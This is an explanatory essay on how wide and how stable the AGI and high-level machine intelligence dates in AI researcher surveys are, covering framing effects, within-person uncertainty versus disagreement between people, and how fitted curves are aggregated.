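# How wide and how stable are the AGI dates that AI researchers give in surveys?

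## The surveys and the two ways they ask for a date

Surveys of AI timelines ask researchers when machines will be able to do all the work that people do, a point that many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The researchers answer in probabilities, which the survey teams turn into distributions over future years. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016. Its central question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

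In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers that question in two ways, using the same definition of HLMI. One group stated how many years would pass before HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, and their median answer was 20 years. Another group stated the chance that HLMI would exist within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. Both figures come from the raw responses tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

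### The curve behind both questions

A respondent who fills in either blank gives part of a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the event will have happened by each future year. The curve can stay flat or rise but cannot fall, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. It need not reach 100%, because a person may think the event might never happen.

Ana, an invented researcher, fills in the survey in 2023. She expects a 10% chance of HLMI after 8 years, a 50% chance after 25 years and a 90% chance after 70 years. Her answers mark three points on her curve, 10% at 2031, 50% at 2048 and 90% at 2093. These years are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of her distribution, and the 50th percentile is also called the median. Her 10–90 range is the 62 years from 2031 to 2093. The last 10% of her probability covers everything after 2093, including the possibility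 that HLMI never arrives.

Now suppose that AI Impacts had asked Ana for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Her beliefs are the same, so she reads the same curve at other places:

| Years from 2023 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance of HLMI by then | 10% | 13% | 40% | 50% | 68% | 90% |
| What she had to supply | the year | the chance | the chance | the year | the chance | the year |

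She gave 8 years for a 10% chance and 25 years for a 50% chance, so to be consistent, her chance for 20 years has to lie between 10% and 50%. It can be anywhere in that range, because her first three answers fix only three points on the curve.

In principle, it should not matter which three points a survey team collects. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, call the two kinds of question logically equivalent apart from the points they sample, but report that respondents did not treat them as equivalent. Some respondents did not describe a possible curve. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, threw out 555 of 17,793 answers from 2023 because the probabilities were lower for later years.

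### What the respondents read

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. The definition ends with "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine surgeon would count even if no hospital wanted to buy it.

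Respondents also have to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so every HLMI date is conditional on that assumption. A researcher who sees a real chance that a war will halt AI research for decades is supposed to ignore it when answering.

After the definition, respondents fill in one of two sets of blanks. The fixed-probabilities question reads "How many years until you expect: a 10% probability of HLMI existing?", then repeats this for 50% and 90%. The fixed-years question reads "How likely is it that HLMI exists", with blanks for 10, 20 and 40 years. The other dated questions use 50 years instead of 40. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the 40 was a typo in the 2016 HLMI question, and the team kept it so that later rounds would stay comparable.

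A smaller group of respondents dates full automation of labor (FAOL) instead. An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines could be built to do it, without human help, "better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". The fixed-probabilities version begins "In how many years do you expect full automation of labor" and has blanks for a small (10%), an even (50%) and a high (90%) chance. In the fixed-years version, respondents say how likely FAOL is within the next 10, 20 and 50 years.

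FAOL seems to describe the same milestone as HLMI, yet researchers date it many decades later. The survey presents the two questions differently. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated and date that too. Unlike the HLMI question, the FAOL question also doesn't tell them to assume that science continues undisturbed.

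### Who answered

AI Impacts and its collaborators recruit people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 they recruited authors from two machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences. In 2023 they added four venues and wrote to every author whose email address they could find, which came to 18,459 working addresses.

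| ESPAI round | Respondents | Response rate | Answers on HLMI | Answers on FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 259 | 97 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 461 | 202 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,714 | 774 |

The 2016 counts for HLMI and FAOL include answers that later cleaning would have removed. The counts in the right-hand columns are much smaller than the number of respondents because the software shows each person a random selection of the questions, to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. Few people skip the questions they see. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

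Recruiting from more venues in 2023 seems to have changed the dates little. Grace and colleagues compared people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the added venues. The two groups' 50% dates differed by about three months for HLMI and by about six years for FAOL, which is small given that the FAOL dates are most of a century away.

With a response rate of 15%, the sample could be skewed. The team tried to limit this by offering $50 for participation and by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. It also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee. The shortage of people from Asia probably makes the survey's dates a little later,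 since respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, as only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would come.

In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and 524 of the 2,652 people they invited took part. The paper's target, machines that can do "every or almost every" task that humans can do now, is slightly easier than ESPAI's. The team also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, which no ESPAI round has set out to do.

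The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has repeatedly surveyed a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists since 2025. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who made accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. When an ESPAI date moves between rounds, part of the movement may come from a change in who replied. LEAP can track how individuals' answers change. 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026.

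LEAP's question about AGI sets a lower bar than ESPAI's question about HLMI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP's eighth wave defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labor. HLMI also covers physical work and has to be cheaper than people.

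Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Then they forecast the year, assuming this happens. The median expert put the probability at 80% and, on that assumption, gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Because these years are also conditional, quoting "2050" alone makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. Someone with exactly these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% of 50%) and would reach even odds only between 2050 and 2065.

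### Two formats, two groups

The ESPAI software randomly assigns each respondent, with equal odds, to fixed-probabilities or fixed-years questions, and respondents keep that format for every dated question in the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that this is meant to reduce confusion. In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities format and 837 in the fixed-years format, for a total two below the headline count.

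The comparison is between two randomly assigned groups of more than 800 people each, so no respondent gives both a 50% and a 30% chance of HLMI within the same 20 years. The two groups should hold much the same mix of beliefs, and a large difference in their answers has to come from how the question was asked.

The conflict in the 2023 medians also does not depend on fitting or averaging curves. On any cumulative curve, the 50% date falls within 20 years exactly when the chance for 20 years is at least 50%. At least half of the fixed-probabilities group put their 50% date at 20 years or sooner. If people were reading points off curves they already had, at least half of the fixed-years group should also have given 50% or more for 20 years. That group's median would then have been at least 50%, but it was 30%.

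We can't tell from random assignment which respondents would have answered differently with the other format. Nearly everyone might change their answer somewhat, or a minority might change theirs a lot while the rest don't change. To find out, a survey team would have to ask the same people both questions, preferably some weeks apart.

### Three kinds of spread

Survey papers are full of ranges of years, and it is easy to mistake one sort of range for another.

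Within-person uncertainty is the spread of a single respondent's distribution. Ana's spread is 62 years, and it would be the same if she were the only person in the survey.

Between-person disagreement is the spread of central dates across respondents. In the 2023 data that Adamczewski tabulated, the respondent at the 15th percentile gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 7 years, and the respondent at the 85th percentile gave it a 50% chance within 50 years. About 70% of the group therefore had a 50% date between 2030 and 2073. The disagreement would be just as large if every respondent were quite sure of their own date. Researchers may underestimate it. In 2016, more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, and in 2023, 44% did.

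Sampling error is the amount by which the average answer would change if a different random set of researchers had replied. Grace and colleagues estimated it for the 2016 survey by bootstrapping. They drew respondents at random from their own sample, allowing repeats, recomputed the average curve, and did this 10,000 times. The confidence interval in their chart is the band that holds the middle 95% of the results at each year.

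Only sampling error shrinks as a survey grows, roughly with the square root of the number of answers. Between 2022 and 2023 the number of answers on HLMI rose from 461 to 1,714, which should cut the sampling error about in half, and the published band did narrow. Grace and colleagues warn in their caption that this reflects the larger sample, not a convergence of opinion. In a small sample, the error can hide a large change. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people from the 2016 survey, the group's 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the 14-year difference was not statistically significant.

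In the ESPAI papers, the bar around each milestone runs from the year with a 25% chance to the year with a 75% chance on the average of everyone's curves. It therefore combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people, without showing how much there is of each. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated the two for LEAP and found that each accounts for roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts. That figure pools all of the panel's questions, though, and the split for AGI dates alone could be different.

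## How wide one researcher's range of dates is

The fixed-probabilities question measures one person's uncertainty most directly, because respondents name both ends of their 10–90 range themselves. For 2016, AI Impacts published median answers for HLMI of 15 years for a 10% chance, 40 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance. For 2023, Adamczewski's tables give 5, 20 and 50 years.

Each of the 2023 figures is the median of a separate set of answers, and possibly very few people wrote all three, so the 45 years between the lowest and highest figures may not be a typical researcher's range. Suppose 101 people take the survey. Fifty write 5, 10 and 20 years, another fifty write 20, 30 and 50, and one writes 5, 20 and 50. The medians are 5, 20 and 50, but 100 of the 101 people have a range of 15 or 30 years. If instead fifty people write 0.5, 20 and 50 years, fifty write 5, 20 and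 500, and the last person still writes 5, 20 and 50, the medians are the same, but almost half of the group has a range of 495 years.

Means don't have this problem, since the mean range equals the mean 90% answer minus the mean 10% answer. But a few enormous answers raised the mean 90% answer for HLMI in 2023 to about 457,000 years.

### What the percentiles imply about individuals

Grace and colleagues have posted the anonymized answers, so anyone can compute the width of each respondent's range. Their chart shows a random subset of individual curves, and Adamczewski's tables summarize each blank separately:

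| Years from 2023 until | 15th percentile answer | Median answer | 85th percentile answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| 90% chance of FAOL | 35 | 100 | 500 |

These percentiles imply that at least half of the respondents had a 10–90 range of 50 years or less for HLMI. Half put their 90% date no more than 50 years away, and a person's range can't be longer than the time until that date.

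At least about 35% of respondents had a range of 30 years or more. About 85% put their 10% date within 20 years, and at least half put their 90% date 50 or more years away, so at least about 35% must have done both. Ranges of several decades were therefore common, but at most half of respondents had a range of more than 50 years.

### Years and ratios

It can help to measure the width of a range as a ratio as well as in years. The ratio is the number of years from the survey to the far date, divided by the number of years from the survey to the near date. For Ana, the invented researcher whose 10% and 90% dates were 8 and 70 years away, the ratio is 8.75.

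Uncertainty can grow by one measure but not by the other. The table calculates both from the median answers, so its widths and ratios do not describe any one person.

| Survey and milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | Width in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 4 |
| 2016, retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 15 | 4 |
| 2016, surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 5 |
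| 2016, AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 4 |
| 2016, one of the last occupations | 50 | 100 | 200 | 150 | 4 |
| 2016, FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 150 | 4 |
| 2016, HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 85 | 6.7 |
| 2023, FAOL | 40 | 70 | 100 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 2023, HLMI | 5 | 20 | 50 | 45 | 10 |

Between 2016 and 2023 the width for HLMI fell from 85 to 45 years, while the ratio rose from 6.7 to 10. The rise in the ratio doesn't require anyone to have become less sure. Someone who gave 15, 40 and 100 years in 2016 and stuck to the same calendar dates would have been 8, 33 and 93 years away from them in 2023. The width would still be 85 years, but the ratio would have gone up to 11.6. (It would be somewhat lower if the person also allowed for the fact that HLMI had not arrived in the meantime.)

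The range narrowed because researchers' answers changed, almost entirely at the late end. The median 10% date moved from 2031 to 2028, while the median 90% date moved from 2116 to 2073.

In the 2016 answers about single occupations, the median 50% date ranges from 10 years for truck drivers to 100 years for one of the last occupations to be automated, but for each occupation the latest date is 4 or 5 times the earliest. For truck drivers, AI researchers and the last occupations, the earliest date is exactly half the middle one and the latest is exactly double it. Researchers may have picked a central date and then halved and doubled it, although medians of separate answers can't establish that individuals did this.

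In 2023, the range for FAOL was wider than the range for HLMI in years (60 against 45) but narrower as a ratio (2.5 against 10). This is odd because FAOL is the more distant event, so one might expect researchers to be less sure of its date. A person with the median FAOL answers would be 90% sure that machines will still be unable to take over at least one occupation in 2063, and also 90% sure that they will be able to do every occupation by 2123. That is a lot of confidence for someone whose range for HLMI runs from 5 to 50 years away. However, different groups of respondents produced the two sets of medians, so no single person need hold both views.

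### An event with the same chance every year

One way to judge whether a ratio of 10 is large is to compare it with the ratio for an event that has the same chance of happening every year until it happens. A person who expects this knows roughly how rare the event is but has no reason to think that any particular year is more likely than the one before.

Call the yearly chance h. The probability that the event still has not happened after t years is (1 − h)^t. The 10% date comes when this probability has dropped to 0.9, and the 90% date when it has dropped to 0.1. Taking logarithms gives the two dates:

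- 10% date: ln 0.9 / ln(1 − h)
- 90% date: ln 0.1 / ln(1 − h)

Dividing the second by the first cancels h and leaves ln 0.1 / ln 0.9, or 2.303 / 0.105, which is about 22. The ratio is therefore the same for a rare event and a common one.

Every ratio in the table is well below 22, the ratio that a constant yearly chance of HLMI would give. For example, a constant chance of 3.4% a year would put the 10% date 3 years away, the 50% date 20 years away and the 90% date 66 years away. The 2023 medians for the 10% and 90% dates, 5 and 50 years, span a narrower range.

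A ratio below 22 usually means the person expects the yearly chance to rise. Someone whose answers matched the 2023 medians for HLMI would give it an average yearly chance of about 2% for the first 5 years, 4% for the next 15 and 5% for the 30 after that. For FAOL, the yearly chance rises much more steeply, from about 0.3% in the first 40 years to 2% in the next 30 and 5% in the 30 after that.

A rising yearly chance is reasonable for a technology that depends on other advances, since it is unlikely to appear before they do. So a ratio below 22 does not by itself show overconfidence. The ratio can also exceed 22. For someone who thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the 10% date is about 2 years away and the 90% date about 160 years away, a ratio of more than 80. Researchers who had little idea how hard HLMI is could therefore defend much wider ranges than the median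 answers.

Some forecasts come close to a constant yearly chance. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a personal 70% interval of about 10 to 120 years, a ratio of 12. A constant yearly chance gives a ratio of 11.7 for an interval from the 15th to the 85th percentile. But Muehlhauser called the estimate unstable and thought he would likely answer 15 to 90 years if he forgot the first estimate and made another. That would halve the ratio to 6 without any new evidence about AI.

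The median expert answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 wave are also close to this pattern. They give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A constant chance of about 2.2% a year gives the same 80% chance before 2100, with corresponding dates of 2036, 2050 and 2068.

### The same kind of question in 2012 and 2013

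ESPAI took its fixed-probabilities question from an earlier survey, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They invited about 550 people, and 170 answered in 2012 and 2013. Its definition of HLMI was easier to satisfy than ESPAI's, since a machine only had to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

| Group | Respondents | Median 10% date | Median 50% date | Median 90% date | Standard deviation of 90% dates |
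|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 515 years |
| AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 202 years |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 675 years |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 342 years |
| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 396 years |

For all respondents together, the 10–90 range of the medians is 53 years. Counted from 2013, the near date is 9 years away and the far date is 62, about 7 times as far, which is much the same ratio as ESPAI found in 2016. Many at the philosophy conference were critical of claims that progress would be easy, while those at the AGI conferences wanted the field to aim for general intelligence. Despite these different attitudes, the 10–90 range of the medians is between 43 and 73 years in each of the four groups.

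The standard deviations are far larger, but they measure how much respondents disagreed with each other about the 90% date, not how wide any one person's range was. A few very late answers can also greatly increase them, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000. If 25 people choose 2100 and one chooses 5000, the standard deviation is about 570 years. Such answers also make the mean later than the median. For the whole sample, the mean 90% date was 2183 and the median was 2075.

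### Never, zero and a hundred million years

Müller and Bostrom also offered a box marked "never". Two people ticked it for a 10% chance, seven for a 50% chance and 28 (16.5% of the sample) for a 90% chance. Ticking "never" only for 90% is consistent, because a probability curve that levels off at 80% never reaches 90%. But the person's 10–90 range then has no end, so its width and ratio are undefined.

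Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of their summary figures. If they had counted "never" as later than every year, the median 90% date would probably have been later than 2075, and the range would have been wider than 53 years.

In ESPAI, a respondent who wants to say "never" has to type it into a blank that asks for a number of years. Grace and colleagues entered such answers as 100,000,000 years and report in the preprint that the exact size of this number made no difference to their analysis. But it makes a big difference to a plain average. The mean 90% answer for HLMI was 457,000 years, which is what four answers of 100 million years would give among the 875 people who got the fixed-probabilities question, even if everyone else had written zero. So about four people probably wrote "never" or something equivalent. The mean for the 50% date was 1,310 years. A single "never"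 would have raised it above 114,000, so apparently nobody gave that answer for the 50% date.

Four people out of 875 is about 0.5%, compared with 16.5% in Müller and Bostrom's survey, even though ESPAI's definition of HLMI is more demanding. The missing box and the shift in opinion toward earlier dates by 2023 could each explain part of the drop. Grace and colleagues also discarded 568 incomplete answers across all the dated questions, and some of these may have come from people who left the 90% field empty because they had no year to put there. If so, discarding them removed some of the widest ranges.

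In the fixed-years format, some respondents gave probabilities of 0% or 100%. At least 15% of the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 0% chance within 10 years. For FAOL, at least half gave 0% for 10 years, and at least 15% still gave 0% for 50 years. More than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople gave a 100% chance that machines would be able to do the job within 50 years.

Many respondents who answered 0% probably meant that the chance was negligible, not that the event could not happen in time. Chances of 0.4% and one in a million both round to 0%, so it is hard to tell from a 0% answer how sure the person was. Respondents can't express such certainty as easily in the fixed-probabilities format, where the only way to give no range is to write the same number in every blank.

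### Width and calibration

A range of several decades doesn't by itself show that a researcher is well calibrated. If a well-calibrated person gives 10–90 ranges for a hundred different events, about 80 of the events should fall inside. If all hundred do, the ranges were too wide. A wide range can also be in the wrong place. Ana's covers 62 years but starts after 2030, so it would miss HLMI if HLMI arrived that year.

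Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, but HLMI is a single event that respondents mostly place in the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that experts have no track record on AGI in particular, which makes their calibration hard to assess. The surveys' nearer milestones are easier to check, since some of their dates have already passed.

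People can also give a wide range of dates without much evidence. Muehlhauser suggests that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to place it 10 to 50 years away, because anything sooner seems implausible and anything later seems overconfident. Answers to a different question fit this suggestion. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a 2024 survey that asked AI researchers when they expected an AI system to have subjective experience. In the fixed-probabilities format, their median dates for 10%, 50% and 90% probability were 2030, 2050 and 2100, or 6, 26 and 76 years away. Members of the public gave the same medians for 10% and 50%, and 2075 for 90%. Scientists have no agreed test for subjective experience in a machine, yet the 10% and 50% dates are within a few years of those for HLMI. The resemblance could be a coincidence, or many respondents may think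 that the two would arrive together, but it would also appear if people gave similar round numbers whenever they were asked about advanced AI.

No arrival date for HLMI would fall within every respondent's range in the 2023 survey. At least 15% of respondents put their 90% date within 15 years, and at least another 15% put their 10% date 20 or more years away. If HLMI arrives in 2040, 17 years after the survey, at least 30% of respondents will have missed it, about half by expecting it too early and half by expecting it too late. Grace and colleagues likewise observe that such varied answers limit how many respondents can be close to the truth. A well-calibrated person's 10–90 ranges miss 20% of the time across many events. Here everyone is forecasting the same event, so even a 30% miss rate would not show whether any particular respondent was well calibrated.

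## How individual answers become one aggregate curve

ESPAI's headline dates, such as a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, come from one aggregate curve for each milestone. AI Impacts and its collaborators build that curve from the answers of everyone who forecast the milestone, in both question formats. They fit a smooth cumulative curve to each respondent's three points, then take the mean of the fitted curves' probabilities for each future year. The aggregate 50% date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%. They have used this method since Grace and colleagues analyzed the 2016 survey.

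The team can't average the raw answers, because half of the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities. Adamczewski points out that comparisons between rounds also need full curves, since a question about the next 20 years refers to a different calendar year in each round. But the fitted curves include estimates that respondents didn't give, because each person only typed three numbers into text boxes and never saw the curve the team drew through them.

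### Fitting a curve to three points

The team uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability that the event has happened within t years is

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. A larger θ stretches the curve along the time axis, while k changes its shape. When k = 1, the event has the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened yet. When k is above 1, that yearly chance starts at zero and rises toward a fixed limit.

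A curve with two parameters can match two points exactly, but those points then fix the rest of the curve, so it may miss the third. Ana, the invented researcher, gave 8, 25 and 70 years for her 10%, 50% and 90% dates. Only one gamma curve passes through 10% at 8 years and 90% at 70 years (k is about 1.73 and θ about 20). At 25 years, that curve is at 44% rather than the 50% she gave.

The fitting program uses least squares to find the k and θ that minimize the sum of (stated probability − fitted probability)² over the three points. For Ana, the best curve has probabilities of about 12%, 48% and 92% at her three dates. It misses each of her stated probabilities by about two percentage points, so it describes her answers reasonably well.

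A gamma curve works much less well for Ben, another invented respondent, who gives 10, 20 and 120 years for 10%, 50% and 90% probability. Ben thinks HLMI will probably come soon but could take a very long time if it doesn't. The least-squares gamma curve matches his 10% and 50% dates but reaches 90% after 35 years instead of 120, which cuts his 10–90 range from 110 years to 25.

This happens because least squares penalizes overshooting a 90% point very little. A fitted curve can't rise above 100%, so the overshoot adds at most (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the total error. Bending the curve closer to Ben's 90% date would make it miss his 10% or 50% point, which would add more error than it removed.

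Adamczewski found this pattern in the real answers. The typical fit was acceptable, but where the gamma curve could not fit all three points closely, it tended to match two and miss the other badly. In the worst cases, the miss was always at the 10% or 90% point. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777.

Adamczewski recommends a different measure of error, the log loss. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, it is

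−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

This is smallest when q equals p and grows without limit as q approaches 0% or 100%. Squared error penalizes fitting 99.98% to a stated 90% about as much as fitting 60% to a stated 50%. Log loss penalizes the first miss about 26 times as much as the second. When Adamczewski refitted the gamma curves with log loss, the extreme misses disappeared. An informal comparison suggested that squared error had produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers, while most of the other fits were about the same under either measure.

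None of this matters much for the aggregate curve, which hardly moved when Adamczewski tried log loss, other standard families of curves, and a purpose-built family that passes through all three points exactly. Adamczewski did not fully understand why, but suggested this was because most of the original fits were acceptable.

I think the arithmetic of averaging explains a good deal of it.

Going from 90% to 99.98% greatly changes the odds but raises one person's curve by only about 10 percentage points. Even if 15% of the curves were 10 points too high in the same year, the mean would be only 1.5 points too high, and in practice some errors are in the opposite direction and offset these.

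### The dates from the 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues published the 10% and 50% dates below. Adamczewski read the 20% and 80% dates off curves made with the same method.

| Milestone | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | 2037 | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |

(One of Adamczewski's tables has 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, but the accompanying text and the published paper both have 2116.)

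The aggregate curve for HLMI takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50% and another 63 years to reach 80%. Quoting only the 50% date, 2047, leaves out this long upper end. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead, such as the 20% and 80% dates.

The upper end of the aggregate curve is also later than most individual answers in the fixed-probabilities format. At least half of that group put their 90% date for HLMI at 2073 or earlier, but the aggregate does not reach even 80% until 2110. This is partly because the aggregate includes the fixed-years group, whose dates are later. Grace and colleagues averaged over both formats because they found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which is more accurate.

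The FAOL date of 2843 deserves little trust. The fixed-years question stops at 50 years, so for about half of the respondents, everything after 2073 is extrapolation. At least 15% of that group gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years. Gamma curves that stay near zero until 2073 all fit such answers equally well, whether they then rise in the 2200s or the 3000s, but which one the fitting program picks affects when the mean reaches 80%.

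### How two confident people make a wide curve

Averaging can produce a wide aggregate curve even when each respondent is fairly sure. Suppose only two people take the survey. Carla is 80% sure HLMI will arrive between 2031 and 2035, and Dev is 80% sure it will arrive between 2081 and 2085.

| By the year | Carla | Dev | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 2033 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 2035 | 90% | 0% | 45% |
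| 2050 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2081 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 2083 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2085 | 100% | 90% | 95% |

Carla and Dev each have a 10–90 range of 4 years, but the mean of their curves reaches 10% around 2032 and 90% around 2084, a range of more than 50 years. The mean curve also stays at about 50% for four decades. Any year in that stretch could serve as its 50% date, although Carla and Dev are both nearly certain that HLMI will not arrive in those decades.

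Real groups of respondents differ in a similar way, though less starkly. The 2016 aggregate curve for HLMI reached 50% after 45 years. Grace and colleagues also drew separate curves by the region where respondents had been undergraduates, and these reached 50% after 30 years for Asia and 74 years for North America.

The law of total variance separates the two sources of width. An aggregate made by averaging is the distribution one gets by picking a respondent at random and then drawing a date at random from that person's distribution. If T is the date and I is the respondent, then

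Var(T) = E[Var(T | I)] + Var(E[T | I])

The term E[Var(T | I)] is the average variance of the respondents' individual forecasts, and it measures within-person uncertainty. The term Var(E[T | I]) is the variance of the respondents' mean dates, and it measures between-person disagreement.

If Carla's and Dev's distributions are roughly bell-shaped, each has a standard deviation of about 1.6 years and a variance of about 2.4. Their mean dates, 2033 and 2083, are each 25 years from the midpoint, 2058, so the variance between them is 25², or 625. Disagreement therefore accounts for more than 99% of the total variance of about 627. If two people both expected HLMI around 2058, each with a standard deviation of 25 years, the total variance would be almost the same, but all of it would come from their own uncertainty.

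Murphy and colleagues applied this law to LEAP. Panelists gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for each quantity, and the team fitted a gamma or beta curve to each panelist's answers, then averaged the curves. Across all questions in this format, within-person uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation among experts, and the rest was disagreement between people. Among members of the public, within-person uncertainty made up 37%.

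How much of the variation comes from within-person uncertainty depends on the question. In forecasts of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, within-person uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation for 2025 and 53% for 2030. In forecasts of AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales, it accounted for 41% for 2027 and 48% for 2040.

None of these questions asked for the date of AGI, so it would be risky to assume that the half-and-half split also holds for HLMI. Most of the LEAP quantities are percentages, which can't exceed 100, whereas a date has no upper limit. Variance gives enormous weight to distant values, so if a single respondent's "never" is entered as 100 million years, nearly all of the variance becomes disagreement between that person and everyone else. Murphy and colleagues also warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails, because they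 had to extrapolate beyond the quartiles respondents gave.

A decomposition can also help show what people disagree about. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagreed about the economic effects mainly because they held different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress.

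### Taking the median instead of the mean

The team could also take the median of respondents' probabilities at each year. Unlike the choice of fitting method, this changes the aggregate a lot. For every milestone that Adamczewski checked, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so its probability is concentrated in fewer years. This happens because a few high probabilities raise the mean in early years, when most are near zero, and a few low ones reduce it in late years, when most are near 100%.

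Taking the median probability at each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but had no proof. The argument is short for an odd number of respondents with steadily rising curves. The median probability in 2050 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of respondents give at least 30% by 2050. Those respondents' 30% dates are no later than 2050, so the median 30% date is no later than 2050 either. The same holds for any other year and probability.

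Means don't have this property, and a few enormous answers would distort a mean of years, as they did with the raw answers.

The median has its own weakness when opinion is split. Suppose three people share Carla's curve and two share Dev's. The median curve is then exactly Carla's, with a 50% date of 2033, and does not reflect Dev's at all. If one of the three switches to Dev's curve, the median curve becomes Dev's and the 50% date jumps to 2083. The mean probability for 2050 would only fall from 60% to 40%.

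The FAOL answers are split in roughly this way. Adamczewski plotted how the respondents' fitted probabilities were distributed in several years:

| Year | Fitted probabilities of FAOL |
|---|---|
| 2040 and 2060 | A large majority very low, with a tail of high ones |
| 2080 and 2100 | One big cluster near 0% and another near 100% |
| 2500 | A majority near 100%, with a substantial tail of low ones |

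The aggregate probability of almost 50% for FAOL by 2100 therefore depends mostly on how many people are in each cluster, and doesn't mean that the typical respondent gives it even odds. The HLMI answers are also skewed, but they don't form two strong clusters in any year.

The tail of low probabilities also helps explain why the mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843. If a quarter of the respondents' curves are still near zero in some year, the mean can't be much above 75%, however sure the others are.

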